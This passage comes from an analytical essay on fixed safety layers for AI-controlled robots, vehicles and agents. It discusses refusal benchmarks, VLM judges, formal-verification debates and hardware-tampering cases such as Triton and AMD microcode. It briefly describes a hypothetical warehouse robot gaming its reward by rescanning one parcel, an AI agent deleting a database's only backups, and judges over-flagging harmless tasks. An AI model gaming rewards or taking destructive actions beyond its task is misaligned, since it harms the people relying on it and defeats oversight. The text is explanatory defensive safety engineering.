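| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Throw things away | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

The values in the first two columns are close because the model had learned movements but very little about when to refuse. A safety layer that read only the arm's position, speed and force could hardly have helped. The objects in a pair differ somewhat in shape and weight, but any limit strict enough to stop the knife would probably have stopped the toy too.

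The low figures in some rows aren't reassuring either. In simulation, π₀ completed 33% of the harmful tasks but came close to completing 61%. It often failed because it dropped something or missed slightly, so a more dexterous robot with the same training would do more harm.

The last column shows how much training can achieve. Chen and colleagues added an equal number of examples in which the robot approached the scene and then withdrew, and harmful completions on the real arm almost vanished without hurting performance on the harmless tasks. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs that looked or sounded alike, including the baby and the knife, which suggests that the models had partly learned surface patterns. This protection is in the network's weights, so it lacks the independence that makes a fixed layer attractive.

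Another test left the robot's model unchanged and added a separate vision-language model as a judge, which could freeze the arm before a movement became hard to undo. The judge caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test, but it also flagged a third of the harmless tasks in the fire category. It caught none of the hazards to property, so the arm still put valuables in the bin. Overall, it caught 83.3% of the hazards and wrongly flagged 13.8% of the harmless tasks. At those rates, if one household request in 100 were hazardous, the judge would catch 83 hazards in 10,000 requests, miss 17 and block about 1,370 harmless tasks.

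Other tests separate physical from semantic failures more explicitly. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight robot models through simulated tasks such as reaching around a human hand holding an object. In the hardest version of that task, the best model succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10.0%. In nearly 39% of runs it failed without colliding, so a rule against collisions would not have applied. The robot might stall until time ran out or twist into a position it couldn't get out of.

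In the semantic part, two other models received a scene and an instruction and had to judge whether the action was safe. One refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those that would cause a physical accident and only 20% of those with a subtler trap. The other refused 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively.

Those models were fairly small, but the problem persists in current ones, which are far more capable. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models as robot controllers, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 drops a phone into water; in another, GPT-6 Astra carries a cup of milk over a power strip. Two examples don't give a failure rate, but they show errors of the relevant kind, since lowering an object into a bowl and carrying a cup across a table are ordinary motions. The paper proposes a planner and three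 safety gates that all work from one shared policy. This keeps the gates consistent, but a hazard missing from the policy would presumably be missed by all three.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests whose results give some support to dividing the work between fixed limits and learned judgement. Leading models had trouble keeping to the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use. According to the summary in *ARC* (2026), models also recognised danger better in text than in video, and the smaller models that can run on the robot itself did worse than large ones in the cloud. A fixed layer is good at enforcing a force limit, because the limit is just a number, but it cannot help with recognising danger.

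### Letting a language model write the rule

A learned model can also identify hazards while a standard mathematical method enforces the limits. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), a large language model identifies dangerous combinations of objects from a description of the scene. For example, the arm may carry a dry sponge over a laptop, but not a cup of water. A control barrier function then keeps the arm out of the forbidden space. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes the constraint directly from a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle", and also handles instructions about order, such as grasping the red cube before the blue one.

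This avoids the sponge-and-knife problem by adding an input to z that states what the arm is holding and what that object could damage. The enforcing part could still be fixed and small, but the rule it enforces now arrives as data, much as Nucleus took its permissions from the system tables. If the language model fails to detect the laptop, or classifies a full cup as empty, the filter will work as designed but enforce the wrong constraint, and the cup will pass over the keyboard.

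### Three cars in a closed lane

A recent case on public roads involved no dangerous motion in the narrow sense. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that on 11 November the department called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo said that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

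If so, a rule that only prevented collisions might not have blocked anything the cars did. This doesn't imply anything about how Waymo's own software works. The lane behind a row of cones may be as smooth and empty as the lane beside it, but it is dangerous because people may be working there on foot and expecting no traffic, and because drivers by convention treat cones as a barrier even where a car would fit between them.

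The rule "do not enter a closed lane" is hard for a machine to follow because it has to know which lanes are closed. If road authorities published the exact coordinates of every closure, a fixed layer could keep a car out of them, just as the Guardrails system kept an F-16 inside its permitted airspace. But the protection would be only as accurate as the list, which would go out of date when crews moved cones during the night. The rule also has exceptions, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a closed lane after a crash. The car should then enter the lane, even if its position and speed are the same as when it should stay out.

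Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo counts 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The regulator's decision doesn't contradict that figure, because entering a closure is a hazard whether or not a crash follows. Collisions are easy to define and count, which makes them attractive both as a statistic and as the basis for a fixed rule, but both leave out hazardous driving that doesn't end in a collision.

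### The wrong goal, safely pursued

The cars went somewhere they should not have been, but a controller can also do the wrong job while staying within every limit and every permitted place. Cui and colleagues found that robots often took a firm, collision-free grip on an object that resembled the one in the instruction. In their example, the robot is told to fetch the black bowl next to a box of cookies, and fetching another bowl does no harm. With two similar pill bottles, the motion would be just as smooth, but the same mistake could kill someone.

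Training can also give a robot the wrong goal. Suppose a company rewards a warehouse robot for each parcel it scans, and the robot learns to scan one parcel over and over. The robot never exceeds a speed or force limit, so the safety layer doesn't stop it. To block this behavior, the layer would need a description of the task, which changes with every instruction.

A Simplex switch allows the controller any action that keeps the machine inside the recoverable set. This is usually enough protection against a clumsy controller, because its worst mistakes tend to be violent movements that would take the machine outside the set. A capable controller with a harmful aim can do much more harm without triggering the switch, because every gentle, precise movement the machine can make stays inside the set.

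### Words and data

A robot can cause harm through speech, without using its motors. A care robot might tell a resident to take her tablets twice, or a warehouse robot might wrongly tell a worker that the shelf above is secure. In both cases, a person carries out the dangerous action. Engineers could place a safety layer in front of the loudspeaker, but no fixed limit on volume or pitch can separate good medical advice from bad.

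*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an AI agent whose job is to keep a database from running out of disk space. The agent finds a nearly full backup volume with a folder named "active", misreads the name, and deletes the folder. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it, but it destroys the database's only restore points. He and Yu argue that fixed policies cannot catch such errors because they check a command's form and permissions but not its context.

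Their example is weaker than their argument, because an engineer could write a fixed rule that refuses any deletion that would leave no tested backup. The rule would limit the state of the system, much like a minimum distance from a wall. But someone has to write that rule before the accident, and another for each other thing an agent might misunderstand.

He and Yu's alternative sends each risky command to a panel of varied AI models, and a fixed gate carries it out only if enough of them approve. In tests on 500 made-up scenarios, the share of unsafe commands that got through fell from 18.5% with a single AI reviewer to 0.3% with the panel. Both percentages exclude ambiguous scenarios, for which rules are hardest to write. A typical panel decision took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk. That delay is acceptable for deleting files, but a vehicle moving at 2 m/s would travel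 2.9 to 8.2 metres before the panel decided.

### Can harm be specified at all?

Tegmark and Omohundro are much more optimistic about rules. They propose hardware that checks proofs, and they say people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely and define exact "guardrails" for them. The top level of their hierarchy of rules might even encode basic human values. They want humans to keep the job of writing specifications, with help from AI.

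Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), replies that a proof covers only symbols, not the world. For example, engineers on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

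Dickson also doubts that anyone can define the harm to be prevented. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to run only with a proof of safety. Dickson says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes. For misinformation, it is unclear what to simulate, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context.

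A commenter on Dickson's post thought this unfair, because related proposals involve narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make any pathogen on a list of known ones. The correction is reasonable and such a rule is well worth having, but it would not cover a new pathogen.

In the discussion below *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He also held that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience and that AI would soon be very good at proofs. He was right about the proofs, but Dickson had already granted that point and saw modelling and specification as the main difficulty. Even if a perfect physical simulation of the care home predicted exactly where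 the knife goes, someone would still have to specify which people there may have one.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour through rules has fundamental limits as well as practical ones. For example, having a system check the meaning of its own outputs is an NP-complete problem even in a simplified form, and most computer scientists believe such problems have no fast general solution. This matters little for a small safety layer, which checks a few numbers and does not judge meaning, but it is a better argument against expecting such a layer to grow gradually into a general judge of harm.

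Both sides accept more of the case for verifying narrow properties than the titles of their papers suggest. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with easier goals than preventing human extinction, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Even that rule treats an employee and someone using the employee's password alike. Dickson expects verification to keep making cars and drones safer without ever proving that they can't crash. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

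Another participant in the discussion of Dickson's post argued that a program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions at once, but nobody knows how to prove that it will never set off a harmful chain of events somewhere else. That proof would have to include everything that could go wrong in the rest of the world. The care-home arm's limits of 0.25 m/s and 10 newtons are provable. They would not stop the knife, but they would stop the arm from breaking a resident's wrist while it was holding the sponge.

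## Can the hardware layer be altered, and how should its mistakes be corrected?

The care-home arm's speed limit protects a resident only while the stored number stays at 0.25 and the logic that reads it stays intact. Most protected logic on sale today can be accessed somehow, because someone has to install, test and repair it. An attacker can misuse the update path, change the settings the logic reads, open the case, exploit a flaw in a supplier's part, or wait for someone to switch on a maintenance mode. A careless technician can do similar damage.

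### Updates from the wrong source

Cisco's routers, switches and firewalls can check their own software each time they start, a process called secure boot. In many models this check relies on an FPGA, the type of reconfigurable chip that held the safety layer in System-Level Simplex. Cisco (2019) disclosed a fault in the code that controlled updates to the chip. An attacker with administrator rights and access to the device's operating system could write a modified configuration to the chip, which could ruin the device or let it start malicious software that the check should have rejected.

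CERT/CC's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019) warns that an attacker's change to the chip would persist, and that the attacker could block later updates, which would prevent the owner from rewriting the chip.

Cisco knew of no malicious use of the flaw, and thought an attack developed for one model was unlikely to work on another. In most cases, staff had to repair the device by reprogramming the chip on site, and a failed attempt could leave it needing new hardware. For some models, Cisco did not expect to release the fix until December 2019, seven months after the disclosure.

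A safety layer in an FPGA would have the same weakness if the neural network's computer could load a new configuration. In S3A, Mohan and colleagues suggested preventing this by turning off the FPGA's programmability in a finished product.

AMD's case, disclosed in 2025, involved a check that really was in read-only memory. AMD corrects mistakes in its processors' microcode by issuing patches. A loader in the processor's read-only memory should accept a patch only if AMD has signed it. Digital signatures of this kind usually work as follows:

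1. The manufacturer uses a mathematical function, called a hash, to reduce the update to a short fingerprint.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key.
3. The device calculates the fingerprint for itself and checks the signature with a matching public key.

This works only if nobody can make a different update with the same fingerprint, because the signature would also be valid for that update. Google's researchers found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash function, according to the notice on Openwall (2025). AMD states in its bulletin that an attacker would need administrator rights on the machine. The server maker MiTAC, relaying AMD's account, adds that the researchers had loaded patches AMD never signed, but that AMD had received no reports of real attacks (*AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, 2025).

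AMD's loader accepted patches that it should have rejected, even though nobody had altered its code. A safety layer could fail in the same way if its rule were stored in rewritable memory and protected by a read-only signature check.

The repair took a long time to reach users. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD "Zen 1" to "Zen 4" Processors Affected by Microcode Signature Verification* (2025). AMD sent computer manufacturers the first fixes 79 days later. Each manufacturer then had to put the fix into a new BIOS, and each owner had to install it. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating system update alone can't fully fix the flaw. A machine with an old BIOS can't load newer microcode, so updated versions of Ubuntu give it the last compatible microcode, from October 2025. In April 2026, more than 18 months after Google's report, Ubuntu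 was still adapting its older versions.

On two older server processor lines, AMD's fix also stops administrators from loading new microcode while the machine is running. This presumably makes those machines harder to attack, but it makes future mistakes slower to fix.

### A key left in the wrong position

A safety instrumented system is a separate set of controllers that shuts down an industrial plant in an emergency. Its role in a plant is similar to that of a safety layer in a robot. In 2017 attackers installed malware called Triton on the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian research institute. Dark Reading's *Triton Malware Still Targeting Energy Firms* quotes the FBI as saying the malware was meant to make safety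 systems "cease operating or to operate in an unsafe manner".

The plant's Schneider Electric Triconex controllers had a physical key switch. According to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), the malware could deploy its payload only if the switch was set to "PROGRAM". Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the switch was in that position during the attack, and that the plant had connected its safety system to the operations network, against standard practice.

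This is fairly good evidence for physical switches, because the attackers seem to have studied this controller closely and still needed the key in the right position. But once the key was in that position, any program on the safety network could use the update path, not just the engineer who had turned the key. Turning it back would not, by itself, have restored logic changed in the meantime.

Schneider Electric advises customers to keep the controllers in locked cabinets, never to leave the switch in "PROGRAM", and to show operators an alarm whenever it is in that position. These measures depend on people noticing and responding. The GEC 4000's Basic Test mode also needed someone at the front panel, but entering it stopped the operating system, so nobody could leave a working machine in it by mistake. A robot's designer can prevent the same mistake by making the update key cut power to the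 motors.

### Settings, open cases and suppliers' parts

An attacker who can't change the logic may be able to change the numbers it uses, as with Nucleus's system tables. NIST's firmware guidelines require a protected device to authenticate changes to critical data as well as to code, according to Samsung Knox's *NIST requirements*, a phone manufacturer's summary. Authentication won't stop an authorised technician from typing 2.5 instead of 0.25 for the care-home arm. Fixed logic can catch this mistake if it holds its own maximum and rejects anything higher.

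Someone with physical access can compromise a device that has no unchangeable part. Siemens' *Missing Immutable Root of Trust in S7-1500 CPU devices* (2023) describes industrial controllers that lack fixed hardware to check their software as it loads, so someone with access to a controller could replace its start-up software. Because the weakness is in the hardware, Siemens released new hardware versions of several models, but it planned no fix for at least one other. It advised customers to let only trusted staff reach the controllers, a precaution that the owner of a delivery robot can't take.

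A manufacturer can also inherit a flaw from a part it buys. Rockwell Automation's Stratix 5950, a security appliance for industrial networks, used Cisco's secure boot and therefore had the same vulnerability. Rockwell's *Stratix 5950 Secure Boot Hardware Tampering Vulnerability* (2020) appeared ten months after Cisco's advisory. A robot maker that buys a finished safety chip could have the same problem. It needs to know whose parts the safety layer depends on, and someone has to watch for those suppliers' warnings.

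### Errors that nobody can correct

Removing the update path closes one of these routes, but it also makes any error permanent. The first code an iPhone runs is in read-only memory inside its main chip. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion describe a flaw in this code that lets someone run their own software on the phone as it starts. The flaw affects iPhones from the 4S to the X, which use Apple's A5 to A11 chips. Apple can't correct it with an update, so the only certain remedy is to replace the phone.

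In 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift disclosed another permanent flaw, this time in the A12 and A13 chips of 2018 and 2019, as described in SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*. Together, the two flaws affect iPhones from the 4S to the 11. Apple missed both, though it had strong reasons to examine this code carefully before making it permanent. Part of the newer flaw is in the hardware, so checking the code alone might not have found it.

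Read-only memory did limit the damage. Restarting a phone with the older flaw undoes whatever the attacker changed, whereas a modified Cisco chip would have stayed modified. Both iPhone attacks also require physical access, so the main concern is stolen, seized or unattended devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*.

A permanent error in a safety layer can hurt someone even if nobody attacks the robot. A limit that was right when the robot left the factory can also become wrong within five years, because the owner has fitted tyres with less grip or a regulator has lowered the permitted speed near people. The IETF, which sets internet standards, considers updates critical for devices that have a long life or are hard to reach. Some GEC 4000s ran for decades, and an industrial robot could easily outlast the assumptions behind its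 limits.

### Detecting changes and recovering from them

In its final guidelines, published in 2018, NIST asks manufacturers to protect devices against unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and recover from them. The firmware company AMI summarises the resulting grades. A *protected* device resists changes but may be unable to repair itself. A *recoverable* one can detect corruption and restore its firmware and critical data. A *resilient* device meets all the guidelines.

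In a robot, a small read-only program could calculate a fingerprint of the safety layer's stored logic before the motors receive power. If the fingerprint didn't match the approved one, the program would load a spare copy. This would catch random memory faults and tampering, but not mistakes in an authorised change.

The spare copy can bring back an error that an update has corrected. Suppose version 1 misjudges ramps, version 2 corrects this, and the spare is still version 1. An attacker who damages version 2 makes the robot restore version 1, including its error. The robot can keep a counter and reject anything older than version 2, but if version 2 then turns out to have a worse error, nobody can go back to version 1. One solution is a recovery mode so restricted that it hardly needs correcting, such as moving at walking pace or slower until a technician arrives.

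### Ways to allow a change

Any route for correcting the layer is also a route for corrupting it. The main options differ in who can use the route and how quickly:

| Method | Who can change what | How fast an error is fixed | What a compromised controller could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only chip in a socket | Anyone who can open the case can replace all the logic | One visit per machine, once new chips exist | Nothing in the chip |
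| One-time fuses | Whoever controls the programming circuit can change each fuse once | At once if a spare fuse covers the error, otherwise only with new hardware | Nothing, unless it can reach the programming circuit |
| Physical key or switch | Anyone with access to the update path while the switch is open | One visit per machine | Nothing while the switch is closed, and possibly everything while it is open |
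| Signed updates | The holder of the signing key can change the logic of every machine | Hours or days, once the correction is ready | Nothing if the signature check is sound |
| Several signatures | An agreed number of key holders, acting together | As above, plus the time to collect approvals | Nothing if the signature check is sound |
| Settings that software can only tighten | Software can make limits stricter, and only a trusted person can relax them | Minutes, if a stricter limit covers the error | It could slow or stop the machine |

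The fuses are tiny links in a chip that a current can change permanently. Designers could use them to lock a finished configuration or to count versions. Designers could also make each blown fuse lower a robot's top speed by 0.1 m/s, but an intruder who reached the programming circuit could then permanently cripple the robot.

Speed is the main argument for signed updates. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 robots, each working 16 hours a day, and discovers an error that injures someone once in every 100,000 robot-hours. If the robots keep running, they will injure 0.16 people a day on average. If a signed update reaches every robot after three days, the expected number of further injuries is about 0.5. If technicians must visit and can fix 20 robots a day, the average robot waits 25 days, and the expected number rises to about 4. If the technicians must first wait six months for a redesigned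 circuit board, it rises to about 33.

The manufacturer has to weigh this against the chance that someone hijacks the updates. If a hijacked update would injure 100 people before anyone could stop the robots, signed updates are better than visits only if the chance of a hijack is below about 3.5% for each such error. These numbers are invented, and a responsible owner would park robots with a known dangerous fault. But the example shows why the answer can differ between a small fleet in one building and a large fleet that someone could hijack with a single stolen key.

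Functional-safety rules slow down every method of correction. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires engineers to analyse the effects of a proposed modification, obtain authorisation, and repeat the affected stages of design and verification. A correction that takes minutes to send may take weeks to prepare. Skipping these steps is risky because a hurried correction can introduce a worse error.

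Requiring several signatures makes a stolen key less useful. If each of three keys has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, and an update needs two of them, the chance that thieves get enough keys is about 0.12%. Requiring two keys rather than all three also allows updates when one key holder is away. If each holder is independently unavailable 10% of the time, a rule that needs all three will block an urgent update 27% of the time, while a rule that needs two will block it 2.8% of the time. Extra signatures would not have helped AMD if all the signers had used the same weak fingerprint, because their signatures would also have matched the forged patch.

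Tighten-only settings avoid much of the trade-off between fast repair and fast attack, because they are fast only in the cautious direction. For the vehicle in the earlier examples, the clear distance that the layer requires before it approves an acceleration a is

D = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

where v is the speed, T is the control period and b is the braking that the layer assumes. Lowering b always increases D while the vehicle is moving forwards. Any command that the layer approves with a lower b is therefore one that it would have approved anyway, so a new setting can't make it approve anything extra. If engineers verify the rule at the highest permitted b, they have covered every lower value too. The setting must affect only the calculation. If it also made the layer brake more gently, lowering it could cause a collision.

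A stricter limit is not always safer. Lowering an aeroplane's maximum speed too far would make it stall, and lowering a pump's maximum dose could deprive a patient of a drug. Settings that can only be tightened suit machines that can safely slow down and stop.

### A choice for one warehouse robot

For example, a robot might carry shelves through a warehouse where people also walk. Its top speed is 2 m/s, its brakes slow it at 2 m/s² on a clean, dry floor, and it runs a check every 0.1 seconds. If the power fails, springs apply the brakes. A neural network drives the robot. The robot's safety layer runs on a separate processor, which has its own lidar and the only path to the motors. The layer's fixed program is in a read-only chip, in a socket behind a sealed cover.

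A reasonable division would be:

| Rule or value | How to make it stricter | How to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule and command deadline | Replace the chip | Replace the chip |
| Absolute maximums for speed (2 m/s) and assumed braking (2 m/s²) | Set a lower site limit | Replace the chip |
| Site limits on speed and assumed braking | Send a message from the warehouse's fleet software | Turn a key at the robot and load a signed value |
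| Temporary limits, such as for a spill | Send a message from the fleet software | Send a message from the fleet software, but only up to the site limit |
| Program that finds obstacles in the lidar data | Turn the key and load an update with two signatures | Turn the key and load an update with two signatures |

The permanent items depend on physics or on how the robot is built. The formula for stopping distance won't change. Nobody could safely raise the 2 m/s maximum without fitting better brakes, and a technician doing that can also replace a chip, so making these items permanent causes little inconvenience. The chip should also contain a rule that limits the robot to 0.2 m/s when settings are missing or unreadable. At that speed, even on a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot would travel only 2 cm before the next check and another 2 cm while stopping, so a soft bumper 5 cm deep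 could absorb the contact.

The braking rate that the hardware layer assumes has to be adjustable because tyres wear and floors differ. Suppose the manufacturer forgot about ramps, and a slope of 1 in 12 reduces the robot's braking from 2 to 1.2 m/s². The warehouse can send the lower figure the same afternoon. The robots will then allow 1.67 m to stop from full speed instead of 1 m, and will work more slowly until someone finds a better solution. A lower figure can't correct every mistake. If the permanent program misread the lidar's units, for example, staff might have to replace the chips, which would take 50 hours of work for 200 robots at 15 minutes each.

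Turning the key to the update position opens the update path and disconnects the motors. A robot left with its key in this position can't move, so staff will notice it, and nobody can change its rules while it is driving among people. The neural network's computer has no connection to the update path in either key position.

An intruder in the fleet software could lower every site limit to zero and halt the warehouse. Staff would then have to reset each robot in person with a key, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes per robot. The shutdown would be expensive, but it wouldn't directly injure anyone. A remote signed reset would be faster, but each one would need a new number so that an intruder couldn't record it and send it again later.

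Spills justify a less secure arrangement, in which the fleet software can remove temporary limits. If relaxing a limit always required a key, staff would have to visit 200 robots whenever a floor dried, and they would probably stop reporting spills. An intruder could use the software to remove a limit while the floor is still wet, but staff can reduce that risk by placing a barrier that the lidar can detect around the spill.

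The obstacle program is the hardest part to classify as permanent or updatable. It is more complicated than the stopping rule, so it is more likely to need correcting, and a different lidar might require a new version. But a malicious version could report clear floor everywhere, and the permanent stopping rule would then let the robot drive into someone at 2 m/s. An update therefore needs both the key and two signatures, one from the manufacturer and one from an independent assessor. A bumper switch wired directly to the brakes would work whatever the obstacle program reported, but at full speed the robot would travel another metre after hitting the person.
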